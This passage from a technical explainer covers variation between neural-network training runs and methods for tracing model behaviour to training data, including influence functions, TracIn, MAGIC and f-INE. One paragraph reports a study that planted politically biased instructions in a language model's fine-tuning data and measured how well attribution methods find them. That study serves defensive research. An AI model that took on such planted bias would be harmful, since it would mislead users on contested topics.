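| Environment | 29.0 | 10.9 | 37.7% |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 | 43.6% |

The five runs in the first row were identical, so they count as one run, and their high average is not evidence that repeatable training works better. The environment group is also hard to compare with the others because its agents played a version of the game that repeated their previous action a quarter of the time.

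Rounding alone produced a spread of 12.4%. The runs in that group had the same starting weights and seeds, and the same experiences for tens of thousands of steps, until the rounding errors grew large enough to change an action.

Five runs per group are too few to rank the sources. Starting weights produced a larger spread than exploratory actions, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Nagarajan and colleagues say they cannot conclude that starting weights matter more than early experience. The spread from the choice of batches was small in the table, which uses each run's last score, but 21.5% when the researchers compared each run's best score, largely because of one unusually good run.

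Even with every seed fixed, the same program gave different learning curves on two machines with different GPUs, operating systems and software versions. An engineer who wants to repeat a training run exactly may therefore need to keep the machine as well as the seeds and the code.

### Variation that engineers can remove

Variation between runs can mislead researchers who compare algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated cheetah ten times with the same algorithm, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curve. A standard statistical test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and some splits will always look uneven, so the exact p-value means little. But published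 comparisons sometimes used fewer than five runs per algorithm, and a difference like this could have been mistaken for an improvement.

In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) looked for the cause of such gaps in a more recent agent that controls simulated bodies from camera images. They ran it with 40 seeds on each of five tasks. On one task, making a two-legged figure walk, most runs did well, but a few failed early and never recovered. These failures accounted for most of the spread.

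The researchers first suspected that unlucky starts caused the variation between runs. For each task, they made ten combinations of starting weights and initial random experience, and trained two agents from each combination with everything else left to chance. If some starts were better than others, two agents with the same start would tend to get similar scores, but their scores were hardly correlated on any task. Starting the agent with image-processing layers from a successful run did not remove the variation either.

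In the failed walking runs, the agent was pushing its joints as hard as it could almost all the time. The network computes a number x for each joint and converts it to an action with the function tanh(x), which keeps the action between −1 and 1. The slope of this function, 1 − tanh²(x), is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.0002 at x = 5. Training multiplies its updates by this slope, so an agent with very large values of x barely learns. All the runs seemed to begin in this state, and most left it later.

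Bjorck and colleagues prevented it by scaling the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer to a fixed overall length. With two further changes, the standard deviation on the walking task fell from 350 to 6 over 40 seeds, and the average score rose from 769 to 964. Over 21 tasks, a version with more changes cut the average standard deviation to less than a third. They tested only one agent on one family of tasks, and an earlier version of the improved agent did worse than the original on two of the 21 tasks.

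Changing the starting weights altered the scores in Breakout, but sharing them did not make scores similar in the control tasks. The two studies' results are compatible because a change in any one factor can alter the course of a run, even though fixing one factor does little to keep two runs similar when everything else varies. A small spread in scores also does not prove that the agents behave alike, since two walkers can earn the same reward with different gaits.

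### A different model or a noisy test?

Two copies of a system can score differently because they differ or because one was luckier in the test. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, separated these explanations on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up a green ball and put it in a basket within 30 seconds. It learned by imitating recordings of a person doing the task, not by exploration. All models trained on the same number of demonstrations saw the same ones. Each test was ten attempts with the ball placed in fixed positions.

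Cowling tested some models twice, with twelve repeat tests in all. The same model's score changed between tests by an average of 2 successes out of 10. Luck alone could explain this, since two sets of ten fair coin flips differ by about 1.8 heads on average. With tests this small, scores of 3 and 5 are no evidence that two seeds produced different models.

For two of the four types of policy in the study, the seeds differed no more than chance would allow, though the tests could have missed moderate differences. The clearest seed effect came from SmolVLA, a small pretrained model that takes images and a written instruction. The four seeds gave these results after training on 200 demonstrations:

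| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts in which the arm never started | 8 | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Successes when it did start | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 7 of 10 |

The models differed in whether they moved at all, with no sign that they differed in skill once moving. In the recordings, the operator typically paused for 2.8 seconds before moving, and some models apparently learned to stay still. Cutting this pause from another policy's training data reduced its failures to start from 106 of 110 attempts to 15 of 150. Cowling did not repeat that test with SmolVLA, so the pause is only a likely cause of the SmolVLA models' failure to move.

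Repeat tests also prevented some false conclusions. With another type of policy and 200 demonstrations, the model trained from one seed scored 3 out of 10 and the model from another seed scored 7, but the second model scored only 2 when Cowling retested it six days later.

The same distinction applies to language models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, a language model from Google. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower task, here judging whether two sentences mean the same. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but most of that came from the limited number of test questions. With an unlimited test, the estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the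 variation came from real differences between the trained models.

### Equal scores, different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT model on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test questions ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

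A copy that ignores word order will get these pairs wrong, because both sentences contain the same words. Ignoring word order must work well enough on ordinary questions, or the scores there would have differed more. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later research found that the copies that used sentence structure and those that ignored it lay in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of weights with low loss, and a straight line from one basin to another crosses a region of higher loss.

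D'Amour, Heller and colleagues gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data but behave differently elsewhere. A version of this problem occurs in unsupervised learning when several sets of factors fit the data equally well. McCoy's result shows that training with labels does not remove the problem.

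It seems to affect large, recent models too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Two runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2 and 68.7 on average, and the variation between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or method that the researchers tried. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41% across three seeds. But all three models always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning averaged between 132 and 152 words.

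### What stays the same

The best public evidence of stability comes from complete training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers ten runs for each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, but started from different weights and grouped the text into different batches. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy and improved at about the same points in training. Probes extracted information on grammar, names and topics about equally well from each run.

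Individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

At the end of training, κ was about 0.5. For four-option questions on which two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, that means they chose the same answer about 62% of the time. Two models with nearly the same score can disagree on many questions.

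Two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, went wrong, with sudden spikes in their loss. Statistics of their weights began to look unusual long before their scores fell. These early signs are of limited use as a warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

The evidence about internal representations also doesn't establish that the models are the same inside. Two networks can encode the same information about grammar in different directions, and a separate probe for each network would succeed in both. *Logic Before Language* (2026) finds that the pattern of similarity between a model's layers correlates at about 0.99 between seeds. But that pattern compares layers within each model, so two models could share it even if their individual features differ.

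As with AlphaZero's piece values and openings, training seems to reproduce most reliably whatever the loss strongly rewards. Ordinary tests are poor at detecting the remaining differences.

### Differences that appear only after more training

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found large differences of this kind in models that looked nearly equal. They trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the cities' coordinates, so each had to form its own internal map. They differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses all fell within a 5% band.

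They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, computing the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On new questions of the same kind, the typical model was 89% accurate. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and 216 of the 278 models scored at or below the researchers' threshold for failure. The loss did not reliably predict which models would succeed. Among the 27 with the lowest loss, only two were in the top group of 15.

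The original training seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed, except for models near the threshold. Yang and Park also took ten runs and paired each one's starting weights with the data orders of the others. Success depended on the combination, since neither the starting weights nor the data order of a successful run reliably led to success when paired with those of another run.

To test whether the internal map was responsible, they trained two poor models further, with a penalty for differences between their activations and those of a good model:

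L = ‖h₅(x) − h₅,good(x)‖²

Here h₅ is the output of the fifth of six layers. After fine-tuning with this penalty still in place, the poor models reached 27% and 28% on the mixed questions. When they were instead trained to imitate the good model's outputs, they scored about 7%, even though their outputs became more like the good model's.

The researchers partly confirmed this in the public PolyPythias models. They taught the models invented facts about which city a person lives in and which country that city is in, then asked for the person's country. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% among runs with 160 million parameters, and from 30% to 54% among those with 410 million. The two unstable runs may account for part of the wider range. Copying a deep layer's activations from a strong run raised the accuracy of the weakest smaller model from 22% to 40%. When the penalty instead tied the model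 to its own earlier activations, accuracy reached 26%.

Yang and Park could not identify which property of the representation caused the difference, and they don't know whether such large gaps occur in full-size models. But benchmark scores from before fine-tuning are clearly not enough to show that two models are interchangeable.

### Causes in one run and causes across runs

For the perceptron in the first section, "this example caused the classification" was true of one run and false of the other. The same can happen with any behaviour that varies between runs. Let B(D, s) be a measure of some behaviour after training on data D with seed s, and let D′ be the same data without the examples under suspicion. There are then two effects to ask about:

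effect in one run = B(D, s) − B(D′, s)

average effect = E_s[B(D, s)] − E_s[B(D′, s)]

where E_s is the average over seeds.

Suppose an engineer trains a model with each of ten random seeds, once with the suspect examples and once without them, and checks each model for a certain fault. Removing the examples eliminates the fault for three seeds, introduces it for two and makes no difference for five. The removal lowers the fault rate by only 10 percentage points, although it changes the outcome for half the seeds. If a hospital uses one of the three models whose fault disappears when the examples are removed, it wants to know about that particular model, and the examples contributed to its fault. A developer deciding whether to delete the examples before training a new model needs the average effect.

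Even in one run, the effect of removing an example is hard to interpret. The removal can shift the examples after it into different batches, so removing an irrelevant example might have changed the outcome just as much. Engineers can check for this by also removing random examples and comparing the results. They can also average results over runs with different random seeds, and some methods of tracing behaviour to data account for the randomness in their estimates.

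Some effects of data hold in every run that researchers have tried. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, on text altered to strengthen or weaken its preference for certain sentence patterns. Across five random seeds, the strengthening data changed the preference score by between +0.66 and +0.84, and the weakening data changed it by between −0.38 and −0.49. A control barely changed it. It is therefore safe to say that the data caused the shift under this fine-tuning procedure, though all five runs began from the same pretrained model.

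Other effects are less consistent. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes three-billion-parameter models trained on artificial sequences of brackets before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the bracket training raised the average benchmark score by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A researcher who ran only the first seed could have drawn the opposite conclusion about grammar from one who ran only the last.

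The number of runs needed to settle such a question grows quickly as the effect gets smaller. If individual runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds for each version of the training, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. That many runs may be practical for fine-tuning, but hardly anyone will pretrain a large language model 40 times to measure the effect of one part of its data.

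## How is a behaviour traced to training data, and how well does it work?

To find out whether one training example contributed to a fault, an engineer can remove it, train the model again and compare the two models. The difference is the example's leave-one-out effect:

leave-one-out effect of z = B(D without z) − B(D)

Here D is the training data, z is the example, and B measures the behaviour, such as the loss on one test question. If the loss goes up when z is left out of D, z helped.

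An engineer who doesn't know which example to suspect would have to repeat the retraining for every example. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images. Based on timings in *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a small network trains on them in three to five minutes on one graphics processor, so testing every image would take three to six months, even with a single random seed. For a large language model, even one retraining is usually too expensive. Training data attribution is the general name for methods that estimate these effects with less computation.

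### Removing an example on paper

Influence functions come from 1970s statistics, and machine-learning researchers adopted them for neural networks in 2017. A model with one parameter θ, trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 9, can show how they work. Its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)², so the average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. Removing the 9 lowers the mean to 1.5, so the leave-one-out effect on θ is −2.5.

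The influence function estimates this from the original model alone. Instead of deleting the example z outright, it reduces the example's weight by a small amount ε:

Q(θ, ε) = J(θ) − ε L(z, θ), with J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

J is the average loss over all N examples. At ε = 0 nothing has changed, and at ε = 1/N the example has gone. At the minimum of Q the slope is zero:

∇J(θ) − ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

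As ε rises from zero, the minimum moves, and the slope has to stay at zero there. A small increase dε changes the slope by −∇L(z, θ) dε. Moving the parameters by dθ changes it by H dθ, where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of J. The two changes have to cancel, so

dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Full removal means ε = 1/N, which gives

change in θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

For the number 9, the slope of the loss at θ = 4 is 4 − 9 = −5, H is 1 and N is 3. The estimate is −5/3, or about −1.67, while the true change is −2.5.

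The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all three losses. Deleting the 9 also deletes a third of the curvature, which leaves 2/3, and −1.67 divided by 2/3 is −2.5. In a larger data set, each example supplies less of the curvature. For an example that lies 5 above the mean, the true change is −5/(N − 1) and the estimate is −5/N:

| Number of examples | True change | Estimate | Shortfall |
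| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −2.5 | −1.67 | 1/3 |
| 10 | −0.556 | −0.5 | 1/10 |
| 1,000 | −0.005005 | −0.005 | 1/1,000 |

The last step goes from the parameters to a behaviour. Multiplying the change in θ by the slope of a test example's loss gives

change in test loss ≈ (1/N) ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is a product of two gradients with the inverse Hessian between them. If both examples push the parameters in the same direction, the product is positive, and removing z increases the test loss. The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which the other examples strongly constrain the parameters.

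For a test value of 0, the formula predicts that removing the 9 lowers the loss by 6.67, and the true fall is 6.88. For a test value of 3, it predicts a fall of 1.67, which is impossible because the loss starts at only 0.5. The loss actually rises by 0.63, because θ moves from 4 to 1.5, passing 3 and ending farther from it than it began. The formula extrapolates in a straight line from the current model, so it is accurate only when the removal changes the model very little.

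### Which assumptions deep networks break

The derivation requires a loss with a single minimum, a training run that reached it, and an invertible Hessian. Simple models such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights can meet these conditions, but deep networks generally don't. A network with more parameters than examples can usually fit the data in many ways, so the loss is flat in some directions, and the formula then divides by a curvature of zero. Engineers also tend to stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save money or avoid overfitting, and the curvature there can be negative.

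The standard fix, described in *Steering by Influence* (2026), replaces H with a related matrix, the Gauss–Newton matrix G, which has no negative curvature under the usual losses. It then adds a small constant λ, called damping, to G's diagonal. With λ = 0.1, the formula divides by 0.1 in a flat direction instead of by zero.

The size of the matrix is a separate problem, since it has a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters, and language models have billions of parameters. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) compares two ways to handle this. LiSSA never builds the matrix. It repeats a calculation that needs less compute, often thousands of times, until it approaches the answer. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its part of the matrix from two much smaller ones. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million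 weights, so its part of the matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each.

### Fragile, or answering a different question?

In 2020, Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi compared influence estimates for neural networks with the results of actual retraining and found that the two often didn't match. The accuracy of the estimates depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the penalty for large weights, the method for inverting the Hessian and the test example. The researchers concluded that influence functions in deep learning are fragile.

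Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between the formula's estimates and actual retraining into five parts. The straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse are true errors. The other three parts are differences between what retraining does and what the formula describes. Retraining starts from new random weights, while the formula starts from the finished model. The formula also uses damping, which retraining lacks, to keep the estimate close to that model. If the original run stopped early, further training changes the model whichever example is removed. In all the networks they tested, these three differences accounted for most of the mismatch.

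Bae and colleagues therefore defined the quantity that damped influence functions do approximate, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimises

(change in outputs on the training data) + (λ/2)(distance moved)² − (1/N)(loss on z)

The finished model unlearns z while keeping its other answers and its weights as close as possible to what they were. Influence estimates closely matched this quantity on a wide variety of tasks. For most networks, the two true errors were at least ten times smaller than the other differences.

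This answers the criticism that the calculation is erratic, and the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. But the PBRF doesn't help an engineer who plans to delete the data and retrain, because the new model will start from random weights. A close match with the PBRF also doesn't show that the network would have behaved differently if it had never seen the example.

A second reply is that a single retraining mostly measures chance. Two runs on identical data already differ, for the reasons in the previous section, and removing one example among thousands usually changes the model much less than changing the random seed does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". It also derives influence functions without requiring a single minimum, provided that the learning rate shrinks suitably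 and the run settles into some minimum. Training of large language models usually stops well before they reach one.

### Following the training run

Other methods look at the steps of training as well as its result. TracIn, from 2020, multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at several points in the run and adds up the products:

TracIn score = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(θₜ, z_test) · ∇L(θₜ, z)

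The one-parameter model from the first section began at w = 1 with a training slope of −16 and a learning rate of 0.05. For a test example with input 1 and target 3, the slope is −4, so the first step's TracIn score is 0.05 × 16 × 4 = 3.2. The test loss fell by 2.56 in that step, from 4 to 1.44. TracIn takes little compute because it needs one gradient per example at each saved checkpoint.

But TracIn doesn't account for how later training alters the change made by a step. Without the first step, w would have been 1 instead of 1.8. Each later step shrinks that gap by 40%, so after ten of them it is 0.005. The first step then makes almost no difference to the finished model, but its TracIn score is still 3.2.

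Unrolled differentiation follows the gap to the end of the run. For plain gradient descent, the effect of leaving z out of step t is

change in test loss ≈ ηₜ ∇L(θ_T, z_test)ᵀ [Π (I − η H)] ∇L(θₜ, z)

where the product Π has one factor for every later step. In the example H is 8, so each factor is 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.6, which is the 40% shrinkage.

Most language models are trained with AdamW, which, unlike plain gradient descent, carries momentum from one step to the next and rescales the step for each parameter. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026), Deng, Hu and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared its estimates with the measured effect of leaving an example out of one step. The rank correlation rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, and from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67 for a one-billion-parameter Llama model, depending on the learning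 rate. The estimates were most accurate when the learning rate was low and few steps remained, because each step adds a small error.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the exact derivative of a test loss with respect to the weight of every training example. It works backwards through training from the finished model, reloading or recomputing the network's state at each step. One pass takes three to five times as much computation as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that the result can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data, but only on one test loss, so a hundred test questions require a hundred passes.

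MAGIC also works only if small changes in the data weights have smooth effects on the result, and many ordinary training procedures don't meet this condition. One workaround is to begin the calculation after the first few hundred steps, but the method then can't trace any of the model's behaviour to the data used in those steps.

### Compressing the gradients, or sampling nearby networks

TRAK, from 2023, approximates the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. It then uses random projection to compress each example's gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, so the matrix to invert is small. It averages the results over several trained models, and computing gradients for all of them takes more computation than any other step.

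Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian altogether. Starting from the trained network, they take many small training steps with added noise and a pull back towards the starting weights. This produces a collection of slightly different networks. They record the losses of each one and compute

influence of z on the test loss = −Cov(L(z), L(z_test))

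where Cov is the covariance. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving z more weight lowers the test loss. For the numbers 1, 2 and 9, the same calculation applied to θ itself gives −1.67 for removing the 9, exactly like the influence function.

Kreer and colleagues used a sampling method that matched EK-FAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia language model, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they did not check accuracy by retraining at that size. On the smallest Pythia model, EK-FAC was more accurate.

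| Method | What it approximates | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | How the finished model responds when an example loses weight | Fitting the curvature of every layer |
| TracIn | The immediate effect of training steps on the test loss | Gradients at many checkpoints |
| TRAK | The response of a linear version of the network | Gradients from several trained models |
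| MAGIC | Nothing: it computes the exact derivative for one run | Three to five training runs per test loss |
| Bayesian influence | The average response of networks near the finished one | Evaluating all the examples on every sampled network |

### Checking predictions by retraining

The usual test of attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, each missing, say, 1% of the examples. They retrain the model on each subset and measure its loss on a test example. The attribution method predicts each loss by adding up its scores for the missing examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured losses, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With four subsets, a method that swaps the middle two but otherwise gets the order right scores 0.8.

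Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for MAGIC on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training data removed, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model from Google, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by large factors. The scores fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line approximation then extends over a larger change in the data.

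These experiments fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so they measured effects in one training run. The older methods were designed to predict the average effect over random seeds, so part of MAGIC's advantage may come from the choice to measure single-run effects.

### Effects on a distribution of runs

Even an average over random seeds can hide how much an example's effect varies between runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical harmful examples with the same average effect. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 point but only in one run out of ten. An engineer who will train once should remove the first, but one who will train many times and keep the best model gains more by removing the second.

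Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore study how a training example changes the whole distribution of outcomes across training runs. They compare runs with and without the example by average, variance, or Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one group would have to move to match the other. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the runs disagree much more. On handwritten digits, their method predicted which images could be removed to make runs more alike with little change in the average, and retraining confirmed the prediction.

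The LDS does not capture effects like these because it compares only averages. A method could get a perfect LDS and still fail to identify the example that makes a fault appear in some runs but not others.

Panda and colleagues ask whether an effect stands out from the randomness of training. Suppose someone sees the test result of one run and has to guess whether the training data included the example. Let α be the chance of wrongly saying that it was missing, and β the chance of wrongly saying that it was there. The strength of the influence is then

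μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If guessing is no better than a coin flip, both errors are 50% and μ is 0. If both errors are 16%, μ is about 2.

Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of retrainings. The f-INE algorithm instead estimates it by comparing gradients throughout a single run. After each pass through the data, it measures how similar the test example's gradient is to that of a batch with the suspect example, and to that of a batch without it. A second model, trained alongside, helps to cancel trends that the two measurements share. This takes much less computation, but it replaces differences between complete runs with differences between batches in one run. The model also trains on the suspect example throughout, so the algorithm never measures a model trained without it.

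The f-INE scores were nevertheless more stable. Across three fine-tuning runs of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, they varied 64% less than scores from LESS, a version of TracIn for language models. The f-INE and TracIn methods were almost equally good at finding mislabelled digits.

### Results on language models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply the method to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their target was the PBRF rather than the result of retraining. Hardly anyone could afford the retraining runs that an LDS requires at that size, so the work showed that the calculation is possible on a large model but not how well it predicts the effect of removing data.

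Later studies have mostly checked their estimates on smaller models or on fine-tuning. Panda and colleagues planted 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden and 50 about abortion in Llama's fine-tuning data, and the model's answers became more negative on both subjects. They then ranked all the fine-tuning examples by influence on those answers. With the ranking method f-INE, the top fifth contained over 60% of the Biden instructions, compared with 44% for another method, LESS, and an expected 20% for a random order. An engineer who read f-INE's top fifth would have a good idea of what was wrong, but deleting it would leave many of the planted instructions in place.

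One of these instructions asked for a short story about Biden's childhood, and the response was subtly biased. f-INE gave this example a score of 2.64, while LESS gave it only 0.04. LESS relies on averages, and the average similarity to the test question's gradient was nearly the same for batches with and without the example. But one set of measurements had a long tail of high values that the other lacked, which f-INE detected because it compares whole distributions.

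Pretraining is harder to trace than fine-tuning because the run is much longer. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. MAGIC failed on a model with 86 million parameters trained for 30,518 steps, because the derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at every backward step. Even growth of 0.4% per step would multiply the derivative by about 10⁵³ over the whole run, and the usual 32-bit format holds numbers only up to about 10³⁸. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but their LDS in two runs was only 0.22 and 0.17, not clearly better than chance.

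MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters and attributed only the next 100 steps. The typical LDS was at least 0.86 at every checkpoint and at least 0.99 at three of them. TracIn with one checkpoint, which is a single product of gradients, scored close to zero in the same tests. An engineer can therefore use MAGIC to find which text mattered during a particular hundred steps, but nobody has shown how to combine such results to explain a full pretraining run.

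The scores for individual blocks of text also depended on the run. When the researchers changed the seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the new ranking of the same blocks had almost no correlation with the old one (between −0.01 and 0.09). An accurate account of one run can therefore be useless for choosing the training data for the next. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that have influenced a model most so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

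### Why one document rarely matters

Suppose ten web pages state the same fact and a model needs only one of them to learn it. Removing any single page changes nothing, so each page's leave-one-out effect is zero, but a model trained without any of the ten would not learn the fact. Attribution methods that add up these individual effects would wrongly predict that removing all ten changes nothing.

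Adding up scores can also give too large a total. If one document states which city a person lives in and another states which country the city is in, a model may need both to name the person's country. If either one is removed, the model can't answer, so each document gets full credit and the total is 200%.

Most abilities probably depend on very many documents that each contribute a little. If 10,000 documents each raise a test score by 0.01 points, together they add 100 points. But suppose the score varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. An engineer would then need about 3,200 runs with one of the documents and 3,200 without it for its effect to be even twice the standard error.

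Removing groups is more practical, as Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment shows. The test problems asked the model to add and then multiply, for example to take 7, add 45 and multiply by 3. The training data contained only single operations and problems in the opposite order, in four formats. Starting from a checkpoint at which the model had just begun to solve the test problems, the researchers removed one format at a time and continued training. The results are averages over three seeds:

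| Removed from the training data | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
| --- | --- |
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

When blocks were scored individually, those made up of worked examples had been more than twice as common as expected among both the 5% that helped most and the 5% that did most harm. Their average score was close to zero, so someone who relied on it would have concluded that worked examples hardly mattered. This pattern recurred when the seed changed, unlike the rankings of single blocks. Some of the drop to zero may be due to the format of the test, which matched that of the worked examples, rather than to the arithmetic itself.

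### Searching for matching text

A much simpler approach is to search the training data for text from the model's response. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does this for the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It highlights passages of a response that appear word for word in the data and shows the documents that contain them.

Lee and colleagues distinguish this kind of evidence, which corroborates an output, from attribution, which estimates what would change if the data were different. A search for one of their add-then-multiply problems would have found no complete match, because the researchers had kept all such problems out of the training data, but the worked examples were still essential to solving them. Conversely, a search for "Paris is the capital of France" would find many documents, and removing any one of them would almost certainly change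 nothing.

If a model's output matches a long, unusual passage that occurs in only one training document, the match is strong evidence that the model got the passage there. Anyone can check such a match, unlike an influence score, by reading the two texts side by side. For other outputs, a search of the training data can at least suggest which group of documents to remove in a retraining experiment.

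## Why is tracing harder when a system gathers its own data?

When an engineer deletes a web page from a language model's training data and retrains the model, the other pages stay the same. An agent that learns from its own actions has no such fixed collection. If it had learned nothing from one episode, it might have acted differently in the next, which would have changed the data it collected from then on.

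An experience can therefore affect a finished agent in two ways. It changes the agent's parameters through an update, and it changes which data the agent collects afterwards. Influence functions, TracIn and similar methods track only the change in parameters. In the earlier slot-machine example, they would miss most of the effect of the one failed pull, after which the learner never tried the better arm again.

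### Replay and recollection

Suppose an agent trained for 1,000 episodes, and an engineer wants to know how it would have turned out if it had learned nothing from episode 50. The engineer can go back to that point, skip the update, and then either train the agent on the recorded episodes 51 to 1,000, which is called replay, or let it play new episodes, which is called recollection. Replay produces one result for each recorded run. With recollection, the results vary because exploration is partly random, so the engineer has to average over many reruns.

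With a fixed data set, the learner has no influence on the later data, so keeping the recorded later data and collecting it again give the same result on average. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that studies of attribution in reinforcement learning often use similar language for different what-if questions. A study has to specify what it removes, what happens to the later data, and what it measures at the end. Rege removes the learning from one experience at one moment of training, because the same experience could have a different effect at another time. The system then collects the later data again, and Rege measures the finished system's performance.

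### A two-round example with opposite answers

Rege proves that replay and recollection can disagree even on whether an experience helped or harmed. The proof uses a learner that chooses between two arms. Here arm A always pays 1, and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.95 and otherwise nothing, so A is slightly better. The learner's policy is a single number p, its probability of pulling A. After each pull, it changes p by the rule

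logit(p_new) = logit(p) + η w r / p, if it pulled A

logit(p_new) = logit(p) − η w r / (1 − p), if it pulled B

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), r is the reward and η is the learning rate. The weight w is normally 1, and setting it to 0 skips the update. Dividing by the probability of the chosen arm gives a larger update to an arm that the learner rarely pulls.

The learner starts at p = 25%, pulls A and receives 1. With a first learning rate of (log 3)/4, or about 0.27, this raises p to exactly 50%. If the learner skips the update, p stays at 25%. In the second round, the learning rate is 2. (The proof covers any second learning rate above 1, provided that B pays often enough.)

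| Second round | Chance, normal run | Final p, normal run | Chance, first update skipped | Final p, first update skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pays | 50% | 98.2% | 25% | 99.9% |
| B pays | 47.5% | 1.8% | 71.25% | 2.3% |
| B pays nothing | 2.5% | 50% | 3.75% | 25% |

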